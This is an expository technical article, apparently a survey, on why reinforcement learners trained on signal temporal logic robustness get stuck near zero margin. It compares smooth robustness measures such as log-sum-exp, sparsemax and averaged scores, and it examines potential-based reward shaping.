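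2. This is true for every positive ρ₂, so A stays at 0 as ρ₂ grows from zero. The slope of A in the ρ₂ direction at the point (0, 0) is therefore 0. By the same argument, so is the slope in the ρ₁ direction.
3. If A is smooth, raising both values from 0 to a small ε changes A by about ε times the sum of the two slopes, which is 0. But idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε, which is a contradiction.

The standard minimum is sound and idempotent, so it cannot be smooth, and indeed it has a kink wherever two requirements tie.

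The first step matters most for a learner stuck at zero, and it uses only soundness and continuity. **If one requirement has a margin of exactly zero, a continuous, sound measure is zero, however large the other margins are.** In the example, as long as the robot peaks at 4, the score is 0 whether the left-hand goal has a margin of 1 or 100. Varnai and Dimarogonas's measure, which they designed to counter shadowing, also returns 0 in this case.

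The same reasoning applies to a whole trajectory, however the measure combines its parts. A trajectory that peaks at exactly 4 and then visits −7 satisfies the formula, so a sound measure must score it at zero or above. Trajectories that peak at 4.01 or 4.0001 violate the formula and must score below zero. Such violating trajectories can be arbitrarily close to the first one, so a continuous measure must score the first one exactly zero.

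There is a way around this for anyone willing to accept a weaker kind of soundness. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, require every violating trajectory to score below zero, but they allow some satisfying ones to do so too. Such a measure still cannot rise above zero when one requirement has no margin, but it can vary below zero. Take the smooth minimum that Gilpin and colleagues use:

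−(1/k) log( exp(−kρ₁) + exp(−kρ₂) )

With k = 10, it gives −0.07 when both requirements are at 0, and almost exactly 0 when one is at 0 and the other at 1. It therefore rewards the robot for extending its trip beyond −6, but it also gives a negative score to a trajectory that satisfies the formula. It still doesn't reward the robot for starting the trip, because the "eventually" half doesn't rise above 0 until the robot passes −6.

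### Objectives that stop paying at zero

In some methods, a final robustness of zero meets the designer's goal. Varnai and Dimarogonas minimise a quantity such as the energy a robot uses, plus a penalty when robustness is negative. Damera and colleagues look for the controls that take the least effort while keeping robustness at zero or above. In both cases, raising robustness above the required level does not improve the objective and may use more energy.

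Suppose the robot on the line minimises its distance travelled plus a large penalty for negative robustness. The right-hand route has length 4 and the trip to −7 has length 7. Neither incurs the penalty, so the zero-robustness policy is optimal. Even if the right-hand goal didn't exist, the robot would stop at −6, where it has travelled 6 and its robustness is zero. Wider exploration cannot fix this, because the learner has already found the optimum.

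A designer can aim for a positive margin instead. Varnai and Dimarogonas aim for at least 0.05 in their experiment, and the formulation of Damera and colleagues also allows a minimum margin. In *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, Meng and Fan (2023) train a neural network to minimise the average of max(0, γ − ρ) over many starting states, where ρ is a smoothed robustness and γ is 0.5. The penalty disappears once ρ reaches 0.5, a cutoff they chose so that training would improve the hard cases rather than add to the margin of easy ones.

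With that loss, the robot's loss is 0.5 if it stops at 4 and zero if it goes to −6.5. But if it has already settled at 4, a small change in either direction still increases the loss. The cutoff sets how much margin is enough, but it doesn't remove the local maximum at 4.

Under some rewards, the incentive to increase the margin fades rather than stops. This happens with the log-sum-exp reward of Aksaray and colleagues once every window has a slightly positive margin. A reward for satisfaction alone is the extreme case, because it gives the same value for margins of 0 and 1.

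### Gradients that reach only a few samples

Robustness equals the value of one predicate at one sample. Except at ties, its derivative is therefore 1 or −1 with respect to that value and 0 with respect to all the others. Damera and colleagues use the terms locality and masking for this dependence on a single operand at a single time.

Suppose the robot moves right by just under one unit per step and peaks at 3.9 at step 4 of a 20-step episode. The score is −0.1 and comes from the right goal at step 4. The first four actions all affect that position, so each gets a gradient. The remaining 16 actions get none, even though they could have taken the robot to −7.

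The gradient also doesn't shrink as robustness nears its maximum. The slope with respect to the robot's peak position is 1 at 3.9 and −1 at 4.1, so a learner that changes the peak position by 0.2 at each update will alternate between these two positions, scoring −0.1 every time.

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization, don't differentiate robustness. They compare the scores of whole trajectories to estimate which actions to make more likely. They still face a form of the same difficulty, because trials that differ only after step 4 get the same score unless one goes past 3.9 or far enough left to change it. When the scores are the same, whatever the algorithm infers about the last 16 actions is noise.

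In longer tasks, the gradient must pass through more time steps. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) train policies by differentiating smoothed robustness through a simulator. They warn that these gradients concentrate on a few critical steps and vanish over long trajectories.

Smoothing spreads the gradient over more samples, but it can then become too thin where the learner needs it. Suppose that k samples violate an "always" requirement, and that N other samples score higher by a gap Δ. With a log-sum-exp minimum of sharpness β, the violating samples together receive this share of the gradient:

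k exp(βΔ) / ( k exp(βΔ) + N )

The worst-case error of this approximation is log(k + N)/β. Damera and colleagues compare methods at a fixed worst-case error, so β has to grow, though slowly, with the number of samples. If the gap is half that error, 10 violating samples receive about 34% of the gradient when there are 400 others and about 14% when there are 4,000. When the gap is smaller than the worst-case error, their share tends to zero as the task gets longer.

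Damera and colleagues measured the weight on violating samples for a simulated seven-jointed arm working beside a person. Under a version of log-sum-exp that never overestimates robustness, that weight fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds. The exact minimum would put all its weight on the worst sample.

A thin or narrow gradient can slow learning at any score, not just at zero. It contributes to learning stalling at zero when a better route exists but depends on samples that currently have no influence, as the trip to −7 does.

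### What a zero margin costs

Suppose the margin varies from run to run, following a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. A run violates the formula when its margin falls below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Average margin | Runs that violate the formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% |
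| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% |

On the left-hand route, let the robot's turning point vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If it aims for −6, it falls short in half of its runs. If it aims for −6.5, it falls short in 16%, and if it aims for −7, in 2.3%. (The robot cannot go beyond −7, but this only cuts off overshoots, which do no harm here.)

The right-hand route is much worse under noise, because the robot misses the goal if it stops short of 4 and breaks the limit if it overshoots. Practically every run fails, and with the same standard deviation of 0.5, the average robustness is about −0.4. A learner that explores with random actions may therefore be stuck at this peak while its recorded scores are clearly negative.

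Thin margins are riskier when a requirement covers many moments. A robot driving beside a wall might have an average margin of two standard deviations at each of ten moments. If the noise at those moments is independent, the chance of at least one violation is about 21%, compared with 2.3% at any single moment.

### Runs that ended near zero, and runs that failed outright

No published experiment appears to have isolated cases where learning stops at zero robustness. Doing so would require the final robustness of every training run and evidence that a policy with higher robustness existed. Most studies report satisfaction rates, which do not distinguish a policy that narrowly misses the specification from one that never gets close.

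The closest example of learning that stops at zero robustness comes from Varnai and Dimarogonas's test task, where a robot must keep revisiting two regions. Of 25 runs with standard robustness and no guidance, 4 ended on a route that the robot was slightly too slow to complete. The distances and speed limit imply that this route can score at most about −0.007, whereas the correct route can reach the required 0.05. This looks like a local maximum just below zero, but Varnai and Dimarogonas plot robustness only for the successful runs, so the plots can't confirm this.

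Leung and Pavone (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, trained a neural controller on robustness alone, and it settled in a local optimum where it always passed to the right of an obstacle. Adding a few human demonstrations to the training improved its performance. This case resembles the two-route example, although such a local optimum can occur at any score.

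Other learners fail the task. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner trained policies with proximal policy optimization to steer a simulated point across a plane, using 2 million steps and 20 random seeds. A baseline with a plain robustness reward satisfied the formula in every evaluation episode when the point only had to reach a target, but in 0% of episodes when it also had to keep its distance from hazards. On the harder task, a version of their own method that penalised every step spent too close to a hazard, with no other help such as easier practice tasks, succeeded in 37%. This is some evidence that the plateau after a violation held the baseline back, which would mean that it was stuck at negative robustness, not at zero.

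Zheng and colleagues also trained single policies by following the gradient of smoothed robustness. On two of six robot tasks, these policies never succeeded in tests with six random seeds and 1,000 starting conditions per seed. One task required a drone to stay in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter another within 2 seconds and then return home. The other required it to knock away two of five pillars without upsetting the plate and block on top. A run counted as successful only if its robustness was positive, so a policy that stopped at exactly zero would also have a success rate of 0%. But a drone that never enters the second region has clearly negative robustness.

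A small positive score can be close to the maximum, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the learner is stuck. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a controller had to keep a speed within 5% of its target during the last 10 seconds of a run. One version satisfied the formula in every run under normal conditions, with an average robustness of 0.044. Perfect tracking would score 0.05, so this is 88% of the maximum.

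An average near zero can also mislead, because positive and negative scores can cancel out even when few of them are close to zero. The patrol policies of Wang and colleagues had a barely positive average, although about a third of their runs violated the formula.

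## Does a different robustness formula remove the problem?

Researchers have proposed replacing the minimum and maximum in the robustness formula with smooth approximations or with averages of all the values. These replacements can speed up learning, and some guarantee a margin, but none removes the choice between two separate routes.

In the formulas below, ρ₁, …, ρₘ are the values combined by a single "and" or "always". For "or" and "eventually", most measures negate the values, apply the formula for "and", and negate the result.

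### Log-sum-exp

The most common replacement is log-sum-exp, which has a version for the minimum as well as the maximum:

smooth minimum = −(1/β) log( exp(−βρ₁) + … + exp(−βρₘ) )

It falls below the true minimum by at most (log m)/β, and the error is largest when all the values are equal. Two values tied at 0 with β = 10 give about −0.069. The slope with respect to ρᵢ is

exp(−βρᵢ) / ( exp(−βρ₁) + … + exp(−βρₘ) )

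These slopes are positive and add up to 1, so they act as weights. At the tie, each value has a weight of one half, and improving either one raises the score. The exact minimum would rise only if both improved. But the larger value's weight shrinks quickly as the values move apart. It is 0.27 when the values are 0 and 0.1, and 0.00005 when they are 0 and 1.

For "or" and "eventually", log-sum-exp exceeds the true maximum, so the measure is unsound. A robot that hovers 0.02 short of its goal for 100 samples scores −0.02 + (log 100)/10, or about 0.44, without ever reaching the goal.

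Damera and colleagues show that "until" is especially prone to this error. Suppose a robot must stay out of a red zone until it reaches a green one during some time window. If it clips the red zone before the window opens and then waits in the green zone, every moment in the window gets the same slightly negative value, because the violation came before all of them. With n tied moments, log-sum-exp adds (log n)/β to that value, which can lift the score above zero.

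The errors add up in nested formulas. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) proves that each layer of maximums can raise the score by its own (log m)/β and each layer of minimums can lower it by the same amount. A positive score proves satisfaction only if it exceeds the total the maximums could have added. With the paper's settings of β = 9 and 200 steps, one "eventually" over the whole episode can add 0.59.

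They also state that, for large enough β, a solution that is best under exact robustness is also best under the smooth score, but this is only approximately true. For example, the function min(x, 2 − 2x) peaks at x = 2/3, while its smooth version peaks at 2/3 − (log 2)/(3β), which approaches 2/3 as β grows but never reaches it.

Li, Ma and Belta used log-sum-exp to train a simulated car with noisy motion. Their algorithm runs a batch of trajectories, adjusts each one to raise its smooth score, and moves the policy toward the improved batch. They compared it with relative entropy policy search trained on exact robustness. The two did about equally well when the car had to reach one goal and avoid an obstacle. When it had to visit three goals in order, the new method learned faster and found a better policy. The comparison changed both the algorithm and the score, so it doesn't isolate the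 effect of smoothing. The formula printed for the easier task takes a smooth minimum over time where "eventually" requires a maximum. If the experiment used that formula, it rewarded the car for being in the goal at every step.

Smoothing replaces the plateau at zero with a slope, but the slope is very shallow at first. In the two-route example, the robot has stopped at 4, where the limit and the right-hand goal both score 0 and the left-hand goal scores −6. If log-sum-exp with β = 1 combines these three values, the score is −0.69. It rises to −0.55 if the robot adds a trip to −5, and to −0.24 if it goes to −7. At the start of the trip, however, the slope is only about 0.001 per unit, and with β = 10 it is below 10⁻²⁵. Getting a useful slope from six units away requires a β so small that an "always" over 100 samples can be off by 4.6.

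### Sound versions

One way to make log-sum-exp sound is to subtract its largest possible error, (log m)/β, from the smooth maximum. The score then cannot exceed the true robustness, and the weights stay the same.

Gilpin and colleagues keep log-sum-exp for the minimum but replace the maximum with a weighted average:

smooth maximum = ( ρ₁ exp(kρ₁) + … + ρₘ exp(kρₘ) ) / ( exp(kρ₁) + … + exp(kρₘ) )

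An average cannot exceed the largest value, so this measure is sound too. It approaches exact robustness as the parameters grow. The slope with respect to ρᵢ is the weight of ρᵢ in the average multiplied by 1 + k(ρᵢ − A), where A is the smooth maximum. The slope is negative when ρᵢ is more than 1/k below A, so improving a poor option can lower the score.

That happens at the start of the two-route example. The right-hand goal scores −4 and the left-hand goal −6, so with k = 1 the smooth maximum is −4.24. If the robot moves one unit left, the left-hand goal improves to −5 and exact robustness stays at −4, but the smooth maximum drops to −4.27, a slight penalty for the step. Log-sum-exp with β = 1 rewards the step, rising from −3.87 to −3.69.

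Gilpin and colleagues tested the measure by planning paths for a simulated wheeled robot from random starting points, with both parameters set to 1. The exact robustness of these paths averaged 0.174, compared with −0.120 for paths planned with log-sum-exp. In another test, the robot had to pass through a narrow gap between obstacles, and they raised the parameters to 10 to find a path. With a parameter of 2, the measure can underestimate the robustness of an "always" over 21 samples by up to 1.5, which would make a safe path through a tight gap look like a collision. At 10, the largest error is 0.3.

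### Averages

The score that Mehdipour and colleagues propose averages all the values, after scaling them to lie between −1 and 1. For "and" and "always", it is:

- If every value is positive: ( (1 + ρ₁) × … × (1 + ρₘ) )^(1/m) − 1.
- Otherwise: the sum of the values that are below zero, divided by m.

This gives 0.55 for values of 0.2 and 1, and 0.2 for values of 0.2 and 0.2, whereas the exact minimum is 0.2 in both cases. If five requirements all score −1, improving any one of them raises the average, so the measure counters shadowing. But once any requirement fails, the measure has zero slope with respect to the satisfied ones.

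The measure also rewards staying in a region. In one example, three signals each peak 0.5 above a threshold, so exact robustness for "eventually" is 0.5 for all of them. The average gives 0.5 to the signal that stays at its peak throughout the window, and 0.25 and 0.125 to the two that peak more briefly. This helped in a test where a simulated robot had to visit two regions while noise disturbed its planned controls. The plan that maximised the average failed in 41% of runs, compared with 58% for the plan that maximised log-sum-exp.

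This measure's weakness is that its score jumps at zero. Values of 0.001 and 1 give a score of 0.41, but values of 0 and 1 give 0. In the two-route example, with distances divided by 10, a robot that stops at 4 scores −0.13 because the measure treats zero as failure. A robot that goes on to 4.1 breaks the limit but scores −0.005. The right-hand goal is now positive, so the "or" no longer counts the distance to the left-hand goal, leaving only the penalty for the small violation. From there, a trip to −7 doesn't change the score, and turning back below 4 lowers it by 0.13. The jump makes the trap deeper and moves it to a trajectory that violates the formula.

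Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta later generalised the measure with adjustable powers, which bring it as close to the exact minimum and maximum as the designer wants. The result always has the same sign as exact robustness, but its size is not a guaranteed margin. In one test by Damera and colleagues, a path with a true margin of 0.3 metres scored 1.69.

### Varnai and Dimarogonas's measure

Varnai and Dimarogonas designed a measure specifically to help learning. Let s be the smallest value, and let dᵢ = (ρᵢ − s)/|s| be the gap between ρᵢ and s, relative to the size of s. Their score for "and" is:

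- If s is negative: s × ( exp(−(1+ν)d₁) + … + exp(−(1+ν)dₘ) ) / ( exp(−νd₁) + … + exp(−νdₘ) ).
- If s is positive: the average of all the values, with weights proportional to exp(−νdᵢ).
- If s is zero: 0.

A larger ν brings the score closer to the exact minimum. When all the values are equal and nonzero, the score's slope with respect to each is 1/m, so increasing any one of them raises the score.

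Raising one requirement's value doesn't always raise the score. With ν = 3, the score is −1 when two requirements are both at −1. If one improves to −0.5 while the other stays at −1, the score rises to −0.93. If the first then improves to 1, the score falls back to almost −1. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that any measure with all the properties they wanted must behave this way. They see this as a benefit because a learner gains most by improving all the requirements more or less together.

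The measure helps little near zero. The relative gap dᵢ divides by |s|, so as the worst value s approaches zero, the weights on all the others vanish. If the worst requirement is at −0.01 and another is at 0.5, the relative gap is 51 and the score is practically the minimum.

They compared their measure with exact robustness and the arithmetic-geometric average on their task of revisiting two regions, where the robot is slightly too slow to complete one of the two candidate routes. The regions were circles of radius 0.2. For 10 seconds, the robot had to return to each one within 4 seconds of its last visit while using little energy.

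The learner used a method that tries random variations of the current policy and moves toward the cheaper ones. In some runs, a feedback controller also guided the robot toward the correct timing, either weakly or strongly. The table shows how many of 25 runs in each setting found a feasible solution:

| Measure | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact robustness | 84% | 100% | 100% |
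| Arithmetic-geometric average | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among the successful runs, those using the new measure satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than those using exact robustness. Without guidance, however, runs using exact robustness found the right route more often, in 21 runs (84%) against 15 (60%), though that difference could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.11). The average's 48% is harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.02). Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that it rewards improvements in single requirements too strongly and that the learning method handles its jumps poorly.

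The results suggest that a robustness measure can speed up progress along a route without making the learner more likely to choose the right route. Even weak guidance eliminated the failures for both exact robustness and the new measure, so it helped more than changing the formula did.

### Giving up soundness

Singh and Saha argue that a reward doesn't need to be sound. They first proposed their measure in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and extended the work in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (2025). It starts from the fact that the minimum of two numbers is half of their sum minus their difference. For m values with a gap δ between the largest and the smallest, the score is

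( ρ₁ + … + ρₘ − δ erf(μδ) ) / m

Here erf is the Gaussian error function, which rises from 0 towards 1, so larger gaps receive a larger share of the full penalty. They set μ = 0.3 and use log-sum-exp to smooth δ. The result always lies between the minimum and the mean. When the values tie, the result has a slope of 1/m with respect to each one.

The drawback is that strong performance on some requirements can hide the failure of another. Values of −0.1, 1 and 1 score about 0.5, although one requirement is violated. Singh and Saha accept this because a learner responds to whether the reward goes up or down, not to its sign. They note that a specification may be too strict for any controller to satisfy and still lead to good behaviour. Accepting such scores is reasonable as long as someone checks the final policy with exact robustness, but an unsound reward may also lead the learner to trade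 safety for progress.

They trained controllers for six simulated walking, running and swimming robots, using the score over a recent window as the reward at each step. Most of the formulas required the robot to exceed a modest forward speed at some point in each window and always to stay upright. They tested each controller with 100 random seeds:

| Robot | Distance, exact robustness | Distance, Singh and Saha | Average exact margin, exact robustness | Average exact margin, Singh and Saha |
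|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 308 | 542 | 7.30 | 12.04 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 17.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 85.0 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Walker | 8.6 | 18.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 7.2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 26.8 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Controllers trained on their measure moved farther on all six robots than those trained on exact robustness or the other replacements. But on every robot except HalfCheetah, which had no safety requirement, the average margin was about the same as with exact robustness, or lower. The controllers trained on exact robustness satisfied the formula by a clear margin without moving far, so they were not stuck at zero.

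Swimmer is the clearest case. Under exact robustness it drifted backwards, yet its average margin matched that of the controller that swam forward. The formula requires only a forward speed above 0.1 at some moment in each window, which a robot can achieve by wriggling in place. An average over the window also rewards sustained speed, which is closer to what the designers wanted, though their formula doesn't require it. Exact robustness with a better formula might produce the same result.

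The case closest to a stall at zero was also a Swimmer, trained on the arithmetic-geometric average. Its average margin was 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across test seeds, and it moved only 0.8. Log-sum-exp did worst overall, but Singh and Saha ran it at β = 1. At that setting, its error over 21 samples can reach 3, which is several times larger than most of the margins in the table. Li and colleagues had found that a larger β gave faster learning and better policies for their simulated car.

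Singh and Saha used 100 seeds to test a finished controller from different starting points. These tests don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated, so the ranking of the measures is less certain than the small standard deviations suggest.

### Sparsemax

Damera and colleagues address the way log-sum-exp's gradient thins out over long tasks. Their replacement for the maximum of values z₁, …, zₘ chooses weights p₁, …, pₘ, which are nonnegative and add up to 1, to maximise

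p₁z₁ + … + pₘzₘ − (γ/2)(p₁² + … + pₘ²)

The penalty spreads the weight over the largest value and those close to it, instead of giving it all to the largest. The solution, called sparsemax, is pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ − θ)/γ, where the threshold θ makes the weights add up to 1. Any value at or below θ gets a weight of exactly zero. These weights are also the gradient.

Adding γ/(2m) to the result gives a smooth maximum that never exceeds the true one. The smooth minimum comes from negating the values, computing the result without that added term, negating it, and subtracting γ/2. In both cases the error is at most (γ/2)(1 − 1/m), so it stays below γ/2 for any number of samples m. For example, two values tied at 0 with γ = 0.4 give a smooth minimum of −0.1.

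They proved two properties:

- **Certified margins.** The smooth robustness of a whole formula never exceeds the exact robustness. It falls short by at most the sum of the errors along one path through the nested operators, a number the designer can calculate in advance. If the smooth score is at least 0.2, the true margin is too. Sound log-sum-exp gives the same kind of guarantee.
- **Weight that doesn't fade.** If k violating samples are worse than all the others by at least Δ, they receive a total weight of at least kΔ/γ, or all of it if that exceeds 1. The number of other samples doesn't matter.

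In the earlier example with 10 violating samples, sparsemax gives them all the weight, whether there are 400 other samples or 4,000.

Damera and colleagues tested this with trajectory optimisation rather than reinforcement learning. The solver uses a known model of the robot's motion and adjusts one sequence of controls by following the gradient. It does not train a policy or explore.

In one test, a simulated wheeled robot had to stay out of a red zone until it reached a green one. On the starting path, the robot cut 0.015 metres into the red zone and then waited just outside it. The solver searched for the least-effort path that kept the smooth robustness of each requirement at or above c. All measures except the generalised averages had a worst-case error of 0.1 metres for each minimum or maximum. The two generalised averages use different powers, and the second is closer to exact robustness.

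| Measure | Score of the violating path | Weight on violating samples, 3 s wait | Same, 130 s wait | Exact robustness of the solution, c = 0 | Same, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 0.024 | 0.68 | 0.19 | −0.058 | 0.146 |
| Sound log-sum-exp | −0.076 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.045 | 0.218 |
| Generalised average (0, 1) | −0.0001 | 0.043 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Generalised average (−10, 10) | −0.009 | 0.71 | 0.60 | below 0.001 | 0.141 |
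| Sparsemax | −0.110 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.087 | 0.248 |

Log-sum-exp gave the violating path a positive score. With c = 0, the solver then saved effort by cutting almost four times deeper into the red zone. It ended with a violation even when it started from a path that cleared the zone by 0.3 metres.

The generalised averages show how an objective that doesn't reward robustness above zero leads to a zero margin. Their sign always matches that of the exact robustness, so with c = 0 the solver reduces effort until the exact robustness is almost zero. Requiring 0.2 didn't secure a true margin of 0.2 either, because the average can be 0.2 when the minimum is much smaller. Sparsemax and sound log-sum-exp underestimate the true robustness, so the true margin is still positive when the smooth score reaches the required level.

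The second test used the simulated arm working beside a person. The arm had to stay out of the person's zone until it had picked up a part, but on its starting path it briefly entered the zone and then waited. Log-sum-exp scored this path at 0.023, although its exact robustness was −0.05. As the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, both versions of log-sum-exp lost most of their weight on the violating samples. That weight fell only from 0.59 to 0.47 under the better generalised average and stayed at 1 under sparsemax.

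Sparsemax typically reached a satisfying trajectory in one or two updates, whatever the length of the task. Sound log-sum-exp took between 4.5 and 19.5 updates, with longer tasks taking more. But the better generalised average was as fast as sparsemax, so the speed doesn't require putting all the weight on the violating samples. The main difference was in the final margins. After 100 updates on the 40-second task, the median exact robustness was about 0.17 for sparsemax, 0.08 to 0.10 for sound log-sum-exp, and at most 0.014 for the generalised averages. The larger margins took more effort, with sparsemax's solutions using 97–98% of the starting path's effort and those of the two averages using about 33% and 66%.

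Sparsemax also has costs:

- At the same worst-case error, it tends to score close ties lower than log-sum-exp does, so it rejects more trajectories that actually satisfy the formula. In a tight space it may leave no acceptable plan. On the 40-second task, 3 of 32 runs never met the solver's own constraint.
- A sample beyond the threshold has no influence at all, so the solver gets no warning that it is about to become critical. In nested formulas, a zero at one level hides the sample from every level above.
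- Damera and colleagues claim faster updates only for first-order methods, which use the gradient but not its rate of change.

The benefits may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimization don't differentiate the formula, so they can't use its gradient weights directly. A method that trains a policy by differentiating through a simulator could use them.

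### Why the choice between two routes remains

Each replacement helps with some causes of stalling:

- **Gradients that reach only a few samples.** Log-sum-exp spreads the gradient but thins it out over long tasks. Sparsemax keeps it on the violating samples.
- **Shadowing.** The averages, Varnai and Dimarogonas's measure, and Singh and Saha's measure all give credit for improving one of several tied requirements. When one requirement is exactly at zero, though, only measures that give up continuity or soundness in one direction can show progress on the others.
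- **Objectives that stop paying at zero.** Sparsemax and sound log-sum-exp let the designer demand a margin and be sure of getting it. The averages do not.

The remaining cause is a local maximum between two routes. Suppose the robot on the line can travel only 8 units in total, and the right-hand goal begins at 3.8 instead of 4. The robot can turn back at 3.9 for a margin of 0.1 or go to −7 for a margin of 1, but not both. The table shows what happens as the robot gradually shortens its trip to the right and uses the saved distance to go left. Each measure combines the values for the limit and the two goals, with exact minimums and maximums over time. The average uses distances divided by 10. Sparsemax has the same worst-case error as log-sum-exp.

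| Turning point on the right | 3.9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furthest point on the left | −0.2 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −7 |
| Exact robustness | 0.10 | −0.80 | −1.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | 0.03 | −0.80 | −1.79 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gilpin and colleagues, k = 10 | 0.03 | −0.80 | −1.82 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic-geometric average | 0.01 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −1.88 | 0 | 1.00 |
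| Singh and Saha, μ = 0.3 | 0.08 | −0.69 | −1.70 | −0.07 | 1.20 |
| Sparsemax | −0.01 | −0.87 | −1.86 | −0.07 | 0.93 |

Every row has a valley between the two routes. A robot that turns back between 1 and 3.8 reaches neither goal, so it violates the formula, and a sound measure has to score it below zero. To remove the valley, a measure would have to score at least some of these failures above a successful trajectory. The learner would then be rewarded for switching from a working route to a failing one, with no guarantee of finding a better route beyond it.

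The two-region experiment suggests that a different formula can still change which route the learner finds first. Once the learner has settled on the worse route, it needs either information that a score for the finished trajectory doesn't provide or a search wide enough to get past the lower-scoring trajectories between the two routes.

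## Can rewards at every step guide the learner past it?

Reward shaping adds rewards during the episode for steps that look like progress, which gives the learner more information than a final score does. But the learner may learn to collect these extra rewards instead of doing the task. If a designer gives the robot on the line a reward of 1 for every unit it moves left and nothing for moving right, the robot can collect more reward by moving back and forth than by finishing.

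### Shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that rates how promising state s is. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential pays, and moving back costs. Over an episode that passes through states s₀ to s_N, the discounted extra rewards add up to

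( γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ) + γ( γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ) + … + γᴺ⁻¹( γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁) )

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The learner can't influence Φ(s₀). If the potential at the end is zero, all trajectories from the same start receive the same total shaping reward, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other shaping reward can make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

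The potential must count as zero in whatever state the episode stops, or shaping can make the learner prefer the wrong end state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. If both keep their potentials, the learner prefers the one with no reward at any discount factor above about 0.1.

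An STL episode usually ends at a fixed time, so any state can be the last one, and the potential has to depend on time as well as the state. The guarantee still holds for such a potential, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes. It also holds when the designer revises the potential during training, as in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026).

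The learner's state must also include any history the potential depends on. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) points out that potentials built from temporal-logic formulas generally depend on more than the current state. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (2021) therefore adds the robot's progress through the task to its state. Each stage has a positive potential until the robot reaches it, and zero potential afterwards. That method uses linear temporal logic, which has no deadlines, but flags or a timed automaton could record progress through an STL task in the same way.

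### Why the learner can still get stuck

Suppose the robot with two routes receives its robustness as a reward at the end of the episode, with γ = 1. To draw it left, we set the potential to minus its distance from position −6. The potential is −6 at the start and −10 at position 4.

A robot that goes left to −7 gets 6 in extra rewards on the way. One that goes right to 4 and stays there also gets a total of 6, because it loses 4 on the way and gains 10 on the last step, when the potential becomes zero. With these rewards added, going left to −7 scores 7, stopping at 4 scores 6, and stopping at 3.9 or 4.1 scores 5.9, so 4 is still a local maximum.

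The same is true of every potential that meets the conditions. **Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so local maxima and plateaus stay where they are.** This shaping doesn't help an algorithm that only compares the returns of whole trajectories from one starting state, such as the relative entropy policy search of Li and colleagues.

Algorithms that learn from single steps can benefit. In Q-learning, a step left from 4 immediately earns a reward of 1, which raises the estimate for that action before the robot has reached −6. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial estimates include the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states lead to high returns.

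*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that shaping lowers the optimal value of every action in state s by Φ(s). If Φ(s) is a perfect guess of the best return available from s, the best action has a shaped value of 0 and every worse action has a negative value. Learning would then be easy because the learner needs to look only one step ahead, but a designer who knew those returns would already have solved the task.

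A poorly guessed potential can slow training, although it doesn't change the optimal policies. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the learner's current value estimates as the potential, so nobody has to design one. But if the learner has never been past −6, those estimates contain no evidence about what lies beyond it.

Ahmad (2026), in *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, built a potential from time window temporal logic, a relative of STL for sequences of timed tasks. A neural network predicts the rest of the trajectory, so the learner can receive a robustness estimate before the episode ends. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, proximal policy optimization learned faster when Ahmad combined shaping with a policy pretrained on recorded data than with shaping alone. A potential can also be built from repaired trajectories, and other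 methods tie extra rewards to timed subgoals.

Breaking the end condition can help the robot escape. If the final potential keeps its value, a robot that stays at 4 scores −4 in total. Its total rises by 1 for every unit it moves back to the left, until the robot reaches −6. From there, small changes to its route can raise its robustness above zero. This works only because the designer already knew that left was better. A strong enough pull to the right would make stopping at 4 the highest-scoring policy.

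### When high margins pay for a violation

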